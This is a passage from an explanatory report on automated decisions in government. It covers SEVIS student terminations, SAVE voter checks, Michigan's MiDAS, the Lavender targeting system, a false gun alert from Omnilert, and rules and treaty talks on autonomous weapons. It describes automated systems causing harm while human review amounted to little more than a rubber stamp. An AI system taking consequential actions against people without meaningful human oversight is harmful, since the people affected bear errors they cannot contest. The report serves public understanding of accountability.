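An agency can correct its record in seconds and consider the matter closed. The correction helps a traveller on his next trip, but it cannot undo the harm the error has already caused, such as a missed wedding.

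### Why delay matters

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong harms 50 people a day. If the agency takes 180 days to find the fault, the system will have harmed 9,000 people.

The harm to each person also grows with the delay. If the agency takes 180 days to find the fault and wrong decisions stay in force until then, people harmed on the first day wait 180 days and those harmed on the last day wait one. If *n* people are harmed each day and the agency finds the fault after *T* days, the total is *nT*(*T* + 1)/2 days of harm.

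| Days until the agency finds the fault | People harmed | Total days of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 700 | 5,250 |
| 90 | 4,500 | about 205,000 |
| 180 | 9,000 | about 815,000 |

Finding the fault in 90 days instead of 180 halves the number of people harmed and cuts the total days of harm by about three quarters.

Even then, the agency may not know whom it has harmed. The system has made 1.8 million decisions in 180 days, and if the wrong ones look like the rest, staff must reopen an average of 200 files to find each mistake. A good log makes this much easier because staff can search it for the cases the fault affected.

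### The student records of spring 2025

In spring 2025 ICE terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the government database that universities rely on to check that a student may study and work.

The best account of how ICE chose the students is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, had sued over the termination of his record. At the hearing on April 29, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, the ICE official whose staff had run the search.

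Watson testified that ICE ran just under 1.3 million names, in batches, through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a federal database of police records. Ten to 20 employees, with help from contractors, did this in two to three weeks. The search returned over 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each hit concerned the same person as the name searched, and sent about 6,400 names to the State Department.

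The matching was fairly accurate. A government lawyer told Reyes that a later check had found 23 false matches, about 0.4% of 6,400. The larger problem was that a correct match could mean very little. NCIC includes missing persons and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* adds that NCIC records crime victims' dealings with the police. Patel was in it because of a reckless-driving citation for speeding, though the case had been dismissed. He said he had already disclosed the citation to the government at least twice.

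Watson insisted that his staff had reviewed every hit, sorting them by the charge and how the case had ended. According to AIP, it is unclear whether this review, or the State Department's, spared anyone. The emails in Patel's case don't suggest much deliberation. ICE sent the State Department a list of 735 students at 4:58 p.m. on April 1, and the department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. One official working without a break would have had less than two minutes for each student.

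The reply divided the students into those with valid visas, which the State Department proposed to revoke, and those without. It asked ICE to terminate the records of the second group. Fifteen minutes later, an ICE division chief ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list. That interval amounts to a little over a second per student. Patel had no valid visa, but this didn't make his presence unlawful, because a visa allows someone to enter the country and a student can lawfully stay after it expires.

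Someone then had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu. The reason entered on Patel's record was "failure to maintain status", although the government's lawyer conceded that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. The lawyer's best guess was that staff had picked this option because it had a box where they could type the details of the police record, but he stressed that it was only a guess.

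### How the students got their records back

None of the roughly 125 students whom Patel's lawyer represented had received any warning, but they learned of the terminations quickly because universities could see them. By the end of April there were about 60 lawsuits. Judges ruled against the government in dozens of cases. On April 25 the government said it would restore the records, at least for the time being, according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

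A student whose record ICE terminated in late March therefore waited about four weeks for it to be restored. That is faster than in most cases in this field, but a student can lose a semester by missing four weeks in April. The Banner reports that the government had cancelled more than 4,700 students' permission to study.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*, Judge Jeffrey White, in California, found that Homeland Security treated SEVIS as the definitive record of a student's status, that universities treated the termination of a record as the loss of that status, and that students lost permission to work and could face deportation. He rejected the government's argument that a termination was only a "red flag" that prompted a university or another agency to investigate. ICE had backdated the restored records, but White concluded that this could not undo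 the disruption to people's studies and jobs.

The students had also lost their visas. Watson estimated that the State Department had revoked more than 3,000, and AIP reports that the department declined to restore them. Students in another case, *Chen v. Noem*, told the court that they still couldn't travel abroad without risking refusal when they returned, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A student with a valid SEVIS record might therefore have to choose between finishing a degree and visiting a dying parent.

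Restored students also had reason to fear that ICE would terminate their records again. On May 22 White issued a nationwide injunction that stopped the government from reversing the restorations or arresting students because of the terminations. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports that he found "no countervailing safety or security concerns". He later narrowed the order so that ICE could arrest a student on new information unrelated to the termination. A November order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) kept the records protected. ICE may not terminate them again without the court's approval, except for reasons set out in the regulations. In this respect the students were better off than Yonas Fikre, who had only the government's promise about the No Fly List.

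As of March 2026, ICE had not resumed the terminations, but the State Department said it had revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with the police.

### How a mistake spreads

Correcting the original record may not be enough to undo a wrong result. In the students' case, ICE turned police records into a spreadsheet, the State Department used it to revoke visas, and restoring the SEVIS records did not reverse those revocations.

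Agencies increasingly share data in this way. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's data on people can feed the border agency's screening. Palantir is a data company that supplies case-management software. This route could explain how an encounter with ICE might affect someone's treatment at an airport, as Nicole Cleland alleges it did, but its existence doesn't show how often border officers stop people because of it.

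Suppose an agency corrects an error and notifies five others that hold copies of the record. If each has a 90% chance of making the correction, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do so is 59%. One uncorrected copy can be enough for a traveller to be stopped. The error can also return to the corrected records if the agency with the uncorrected copy sends its data to the others in a routine update.

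A single shared database might solve this because officials could correct a mistake once for everyone, but it would also spread any new mistake to everyone at once. Information that was adequate for one purpose may also be unreliable for another. The dispute over SAVE is about a database of this kind.

### The SAVE citizenship database

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a federal system that Congress initiated in 1986 so that agencies could check immigrants' status before paying benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, let states check many people at once, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. TPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states ran tens of millions of voter records through the system.

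SAVE wrongly flagged some citizens as possible foreigners, including at least 87 people in Texas, according to an investigation cited in The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*. The official in charge of SAVE told the investigators that it can't always find the latest information on citizenship. This particularly affects immigrants who have since become citizens, because their old records may have been correct when they were made. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). The share of mistakes could be higher, since some of the others may have been citizens who had not yet shown proof.

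On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the expanded system. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the system as an unlawful centralised database of citizens' private information. According to The Texas Tribune, she found that states were "actively removing United States citizens from voter rolls based on inaccurate information".

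The Department of Homeland Security's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) argued that some of the alleged harms came from the independent decisions of state officials. If that is right, correcting SAVE would not by itself put any voter back on a roll. Each state would have to do that, after first finding out which of its removals relied on a bad record.

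In September, an appeals court refused by two votes to one to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. The court also put the appeal on a faster schedule.

On September 25, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend Sooknanan's decision, letting the government use the expanded system again while the appeal continues (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026)). The majority relied on a 1996 statute about access to information and thought the government would probably win. The ruling was on an emergency application, so the courts still have to decide whether the system is lawful.

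Both sides argued that a mistake by the Court could not be undone. The government said that a later victory "would come too late for the 2026 midterms". Justice Jackson, dissenting, objected that the majority had ignored the harm to lawful voters. A state can restore a voter's registration in a minute, but if it does so after election day, she cannot recover her vote in that election.

Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election, when there may be too little time to correct mistakes. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the majority acknowledged that this ban limited the effect of its ruling, but pointed out that states could still investigate individual voters. How much the ban protects voters therefore depends on what an individual investigation involves. If a clerk simply looks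 up each voter in SAVE and accepts the result, the same mistakes will still occur, though more slowly.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's experience with MiDAS, the system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, suggests that returning money can take far longer than restoring a student's record, even though money looks like the easiest thing to restore because any dollar can replace another.

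MiDAS began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. Its well-known 93% error rate applies to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state later examined 62,784 cases dating up to August 2015 and found some 44,000 false accusations, about 70%, according to Michigan Public's *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle “a drop in the bucket”* (2017). Cases handled by staff must therefore have been wrong less often than the automatic ones, though an error rate below 93% can still be high.

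Michigan took people's wages and income tax refunds without waiting for them to pay, and the state Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) concedes that people lost this money without due process.

After its 2017 review, Michigan began refunding nearly $21 million. Victims had also sued for damages in 2015, but the state fought the case for seven years and settled for $20 million only after losing in the Michigan Supreme Court. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, with about 3,200 people due to share the money (Bridge Michigan). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts their wait at nearly nine years. Lawyers received about $6.5 million, leaving an average of roughly $4,200 for each claimant.

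MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge as calling the settlement "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent. Michigan Public (2022) reports that it excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date. The gap between 3,200 claimants and 44,000 false accusations is partly explained by people who had already received refunds, and others may never have paid anything, but it still shows that the lawsuit addressed only a small part of the damage.

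Returning the same amount years later is not full repayment either. If the state takes $5,000 from a man who could have earned 5% a year on it, he needs about $8,100 ten years later to be no worse off. If he has to borrow the $5,000 at 20% a year and can't repay any of it, he will owe about $31,000 after ten years. Lost money can also cause other losses. One woman caught up in the scandal declared bankruptcy, according to Bridge Magazine, and a cheque in 2024 came too late to prevent it.

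### Why the students got relief sooner

In principle, money is easier to restore than liberty or movement. A state can repay a wrongful fine with interest, but nobody can give back the six months Angela Lipps spent in jail after a false face match. Compensation is even less adequate when the mistake kills someone.

A harm that money could have repaired can become irreparable because of how courts treat urgent cases. To get a court order before trial, an American plaintiff usually has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not put right. A student about to miss his final exams can show this. A worker who has lost part of his wages usually can't, since the state can repay him if he wins. He therefore has to wait for a judgment, and the delay can do damage that repayment no longer covers.

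Restoring the students' records also cost little. ICE had to change a database entry, while Michigan had to pay money, which governments have an obvious reason to resist. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded welfare repayments that people did not owe, raised the same difficulty. The comparison is limited because the students got back only what was easy to restore, and they are still waiting for many of the visas.

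### Whether to hear the person first

The surest way to avoid having to reverse a decision is to hear from the person before it takes effect. Judge Reyes said that if the government had written to Patel that it was about to terminate his record for violating his status, he or his lawyers would have replied that he had not violated it, and the mistake would have been caught before the termination.

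Reviewing the replies would not have been very expensive. Twenty employees dividing up the 6,400 replies and spending half an hour on each would have finished in about four working weeks. Instead, the government defended some 60 lawsuits, and the students had to pay lawyers to correct a mistake they hadn't made.

The case for acting first is that a government cannot undo an attack either. If TSA finds an hour before departure that a passenger matches the No Fly List, it can't hold a hearing while the aircraft waits, and letting him board could lead to hundreds of deaths. Advance warning can also defeat the purpose of an arrest or an asset freeze, because the person may flee or empty his account.

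The choice can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is a real threat, *W* the expected harm from waiting if he is, and *H* the lasting harm from acting at once if he isn't. Acting first is better when

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*H*

In the first airport example, where 9% of the people flagged were threats, *W* has to be at least about ten times *H*. The harm from a bomb on an aircraft is easily more than ten times the harm from a missed flight. Terminating a student's record over an old speeding case falls far short of that ratio, because waiting a month for his reply would have endangered nobody.

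Nobody can measure *W* or *H* precisely, but comparing them explains why reversibility matters. *H* counts only the harm that remains after the agency has corrected its mistake. An agency that can repair its errors quickly and completely may therefore act first on weaker evidence than one that can't.

Officials may wrongly assume that their actions are easy to reverse. ICE's lawyers called the terminations a red flag, but students and universities had to act on what was in the records. Judge White saw an instinct to "move fast and break things" (Reason). That approach is tolerable for an app, which the developer can usually fix afterwards, but the effects of terminating a student's record may be harder to undo.

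Officials can also act without imposing the full penalty. Reyes suggested that ICE could have asked the universities to look into the students it had matched. ICE's staff had sorted the hits by charge and outcome, so the agency could have acted immediately against anyone with a recent conviction for violence and written to the rest. Similarly, when a passenger is stopped at the gate, officials could refuse him only that flight and hear his side within days.

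A temporary measure should also end automatically unless an official confirms it after hearing from the person. Without a time limit, the agency has little reason to hurry, and the measure can last for years. In the earlier example, a 14-day limit would cut the harm from about 815,000 days to about 121,000 even if nobody found the fault for six months, as long as officials did not simply confirm the wrong decisions. The limit would sometimes release a dangerous person because an official missed the deadline, so an agency would need enough staff to hear every urgent case in time.

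## When the result is the use of force

ICE could restore a student's record, and a judge can order a detained man's release, but nobody can reverse a wrong decision that has killed someone. An audit may protect the next person and a court may compensate the victim's family, but any safeguard meant for the victim has to work before the attack.

Waiting can also kill people, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The law therefore lets soldiers kill without a hearing, and instead puts duties on the people who plan and order attacks.

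Police generally have less freedom than soldiers to use deadly force. In most countries they may use it only against someone who poses a serious and immediate threat, so an officer can learn a lot from seeing that a suspect's hands are empty. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep. The target's behaviour may then give no sign that the attacker has the wrong man, so much more depends on the earlier decision to put him on a list.

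### What the law asks before an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest statement of an attacker's duties. Israel and the United States haven't joined it, but they accept the basic principles described here as binding.

*Distinction* means that an attacker may target enemy fighters but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. Under the protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

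Software can supply much of the information these duties require, but not all of the judgement.

| Question before an attack | What software can supply | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this man a fighter? | His contacts, calls and movements | Whether they show that he fights or only that he knows people who do |
| Is he trying to surrender? | Images of his posture and movements | What he means by them |
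| How many civilians might die? | An estimate from phone signals and the size of the building | Whether the estimate is recent and reliable enough to act on |
| Would those deaths be excessive? | Past decisions in similar cases | How much the military advantage is worth |
| Is there a less harmful way? | Other weapons and times | How much extra risk the attacker's own troops should take |

The question about excessive deaths is the hardest to automate, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. In the *Galić* case (2003), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. An army could instead give its software a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths, but the advantage of killing a particular man depends on what he is doing at the time. A fixed number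 can work as an upper limit, but if officers treat it as permission, nobody has judged whether the deaths expected from that particular attack would be excessive.

### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from one investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), written for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

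According to these officers, Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The army gave it data on known militants, and it searched for others with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 gives examples of what such software might look for, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones frequently. Lavender scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

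Israeli army commanders set the score at which the Lavender system marked someone as a potential target, and the list grew or shrank as they moved that threshold. Sources told +972 Magazine that the list reached as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza.

The officers said intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, an error rate of about 10%. The army then approved wide use of the list, about two weeks into the war.

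If 10% of the 37,000 were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. But if that 10% came from staff checking 300 people and finding 30 mistakes, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,600 and 5,100.

The error rate could also be higher, because a lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely. Suppose that 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are mistakes, as are 30% of the next 17,000. The full list then contains 7,100 mistakes, or 19%, and a sample taken before commanders lowered the threshold would not show this. The staff also reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A clerk or an ordinary policeman could be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target.

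The officers described very little human review. In the passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, a source says staff were often only a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, only to confirm that he was male. They did not have to examine the intelligence behind the score. A woman's voice on the phone indicated a mistake, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The check couldn't reveal that a man shared a militant's nickname or had been given a militant's old phone.

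One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 100 officers had divided the list among them and spent an hour on each name, they would have needed a little over nine weeks. That is a lot of work for an army in the first weeks of a war, but not impossible.

The sources also said that the army often bombed marked men at home. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when one of these men entered his family's house. Two of the sources said that in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

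A more accurate list would do nothing for these families. The earlier comparison between acting at once and waiting needs another term, *C*, for the expected harm to bystanders. Acting at once is better when

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *C*

Suppose a strike on a suspected militant would also kill five bystanders, and each innocent death counts as one. If he is a militant with 90% probability, the harm he would do as a militant if left alive has to exceed about 5.7 deaths to justify the strike. If he is certainly a militant, it still has to exceed five. The law doesn't reduce proportionality to arithmetic like this, but the example shows that better identification would remove little of the harm.

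The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it used no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people the army had approved for attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

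Part of this disagreement may be about words, since a database can also contain scores. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant and whether analysts really checked its output.

Later reporting supports the officers' account that such software existed. A week after the investigation appeared, the Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 lecture by a colonel from Unit 8200. He explained that his unit had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from known ones, by ranking people and setting a threshold, and said that humans made the final decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. That fits the +972 account of how many deaths the army would accept.

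The error rate and the 20-second check have less support. The Guardian also published the officers' claims, but +972 had shared their accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so this wasn't independent confirmation. The six officers had worked with the system and are good witnesses to what they saw, but they may not know how every unit behaved. No independent test of Lavender's accuracy is public.

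If their account is right, Lavender mainly determined which junior militants the army tried to kill, because the check that followed could overturn its selection only if the target was a woman. Commanders still set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, and officers approved the strikes.

### A crisp packet at a Maryland school

A human review can reach the right answer and still fail to prevent the use of force, as an incident outside a school near Baltimore showed in October 2025. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice at Kenwood High School. He put the empty packet in his pocket, and minutes later police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, according to The Baltimore Banner.

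A program called Omnilert, which analyses video from more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools, had mistaken the packet for a gun. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that the program's maker blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way he was holding it.

Particle News, a news aggregator, gives the times from school district records. Omnilert raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal, Kate Smith, didn't know it had been cancelled. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police for support. They reached Allen at about 7:23.

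The safety staff did their job well. They had the authority to reject the alert and did so within two minutes. But the cancellation didn't reach the principal in the 11 minutes before she made her report, or the police in the 17 minutes before they arrived. The officers were responding to a school principal's report, passed on by a colleague, which must have sounded more reliable than a camera alert.

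The sergeant in Reno trusted the software despite seeing contrary evidence. Nobody in this chain did that, because the people who acted didn't have the contrary evidence. The system could alert principals and police only after a reviewer has confirmed the alert, though that would delay the response if the gun were real. Alternatively, the software could send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and the police could telephone the safety office on their way. The district retrained administrators and its police partners that November.

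Omnilert and the school district both said the system had worked as designed, which is true in the sense that the design relies on people to reject false alarms. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alarm every ten years, the district would have about 700 a year, or nearly two a day. A district with that many cameras needs a reliable way to call off the police, because it will have to do so often.

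Allen is black, and his family and others said the software was racially biased, though a single alert is poor evidence for or against that claim. The state's Inspector General for Education rejected the claim, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

### Whether machines might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case for letting machines decide when to fire. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that they need not be perfect because soldiers also break those laws.

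A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if the delay destroys it. It has no motive to avenge a dead friend. It could also record and report the crimes of the soldiers beside it. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

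He also proposed a design he called an ethical governor. Before the robot fires, a separate part of its software checks the planned attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law and the army's orders. If the attack breaks any of them, the robot can't fire.

This design would work best for prohibitions that an engineer can state exactly, such as a ban on firing into a marked hospital compound. A rule that identifies civilians in a city where fighters wear no uniform is much harder to write. A governor would also apply whatever limits commanders set, so if they allowed 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, it would permit a strike on one that was expected to kill 19 civilians.

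Lavender offers some evidence on both sides. One officer told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, a view close to Arkin's. He also said of the killing, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Software without anger may restrain an angry soldier, but it may also make people more willing to approve attacks.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses his own mistake to argue against Arkin's position. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

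He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he thinks a soldier can infer intent from context, whereas software only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, where the surroundings are simpler.

His argument is better than his example. Ramos had experience, good troops and all the available context, and he still chose wrongly. He thinks that software which flagged contradictions between his sources might have prevented the mistake. That is a reason to give officers such software, but it doesn't show that a human should make the final decision when human and machine judgements differ. An army would have to compare human and machine errors in the same conditions to settle that, and good results in open country would prove little about a crowded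 street.

### Killing without deliberation

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that better accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify these weapons. He thinks nobody may lawfully take a life without considering whether the killing is justified in that case. This requires weighing reasons and interpreting rules, and he doesn't believe software does either. He concludes that states have a duty not to hand the decision over to it. This is the most demanding form of the general argument for a human decision, because the person killed can never give their side afterwards.

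One reply to Asaro is that a commander can do the weighing before releasing the weapon. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. A commander who sends one over an air-defence site for half an hour knows roughly what it will hit and who is nearby. He can't know this about a drone that spends a day looking for armed men in a town. So Asaro's argument counts strongly against weapons whose targets their users can't foresee, but only weakly against those confined to a predictable target in a small area.

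Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, put more weight on dignity. In 2013 he asked states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He thought that letting machines kill people treats those people as objects to process and leaves them with nobody whose humanity they could appeal to.

The obvious reply to the objection about dignity is that war already kills people without anyone considering them as individuals. A man under an artillery barrage can't appeal to the gunner, who never sees him, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If an autonomous weapon halved the number of civilians killed, most civilians would surely care more about the lower risk than about whether their deaths would be dignified.

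Heyns could respond that somebody at least decided to fire the artillery there, and that many states banned landmines partly because nobody decides whom they kill. But then the quality of the decision matters more than who formally takes it. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a human approved every strike after 20 seconds, and nobody considered most of the targets as individuals. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should object to that almost as much as to a robot making the decision.

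### The American directive

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was first issued in 2012 and later rewritten. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

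Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is vague on purpose. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level depends on the situation.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and it remains true of the later one. Supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt from these approvals, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review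 when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since included a provision on notice of waivers in its defence act for 2026.

The boundary between the categories isn't always clear. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, they may no longer be attacking the group the commander chose. They may find different tanks, or a tank beside a house that wasn't near the original formation.

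The definitions also don't cover software like Lavender, which chose people as targets but didn't fire at them. A bomb that a pilot drops on a house isn't an autonomous weapon, even if a program picked the man inside and an officer spent 20 seconds checking that choice. A military could therefore comply fully with a rule about autonomous weapons while using software to choose whom to kill.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, so a supplier that objected to how the military used its product would have little power to stop that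 use.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to warn about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline was September 3, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

A Senate committee has proposed making the vague standard more exact. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the military record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The records would be especially useful because an investigator could use them to see what an officer knew when approving an attack.

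### American targeting in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, moving towards more automation, but did not announce the change. Bloomberg saw the text, and its story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. In that chapter, the Pentagon predicts a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

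A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That could be true of current practice while the doctrine describes later plans. But the officers who reportedly checked Lavender's targets were also "in the loop", so the official's assurance is only reassuring if the human's review is meaningful.

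Just Security reports that AI is already automating or advising on parts of targeting in the war with Iran. Bloomberg mentions a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but its account does not link AI to the choice of that target.

GAO, the auditor that examined Secure Flight, published an audit of military AI on October 14. It surveyed officials working on ten of more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets on the battlefield. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that manages training on the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

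These answers come from a small group, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the lack of monitoring is still a serious problem. Lavender's reported accuracy came from one sample early in the war, and only continued checks could show whether it stayed the same as the threshold and the population changed.

The number of such systems will probably grow quickly. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots across the armed forces. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

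### The talks on a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible new instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian report.

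The treaty's members met in Geneva that November and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief still called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

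Support for negotiations is broad. The Red Cross pointed to a call by 163 states in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames this rule for years of stalemate. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as with the 1997 landmine ban, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty without the main military powers might discourage some uses of autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to have them.

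The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. This could still allow a missile defence system or a drone that targets radars, and it applies the strictest rule where targets are hardest to identify.

Even that proposal might not cover Lavender. Prompt Media, writing before the Geneva meeting, classed Lavender as a tool that helps choose targets and warned against confusing it with a weapon that attacks by itself. Existing law still applies, because whoever orders a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever produced the name. The law sets no minimum time for this, so an army can argue that 20 seconds was all it could spare. A protocol that covered target lists could close this gap by requiring evidence from outside the software before each attack, and a record of what the officer looked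 at.

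## Who is accountable for an automated decision

A record of what an officer looked at before ordering an attack does little for accountability unless somebody reads it, questions the officer and can act on a bad answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, either one official or a whole agency, has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

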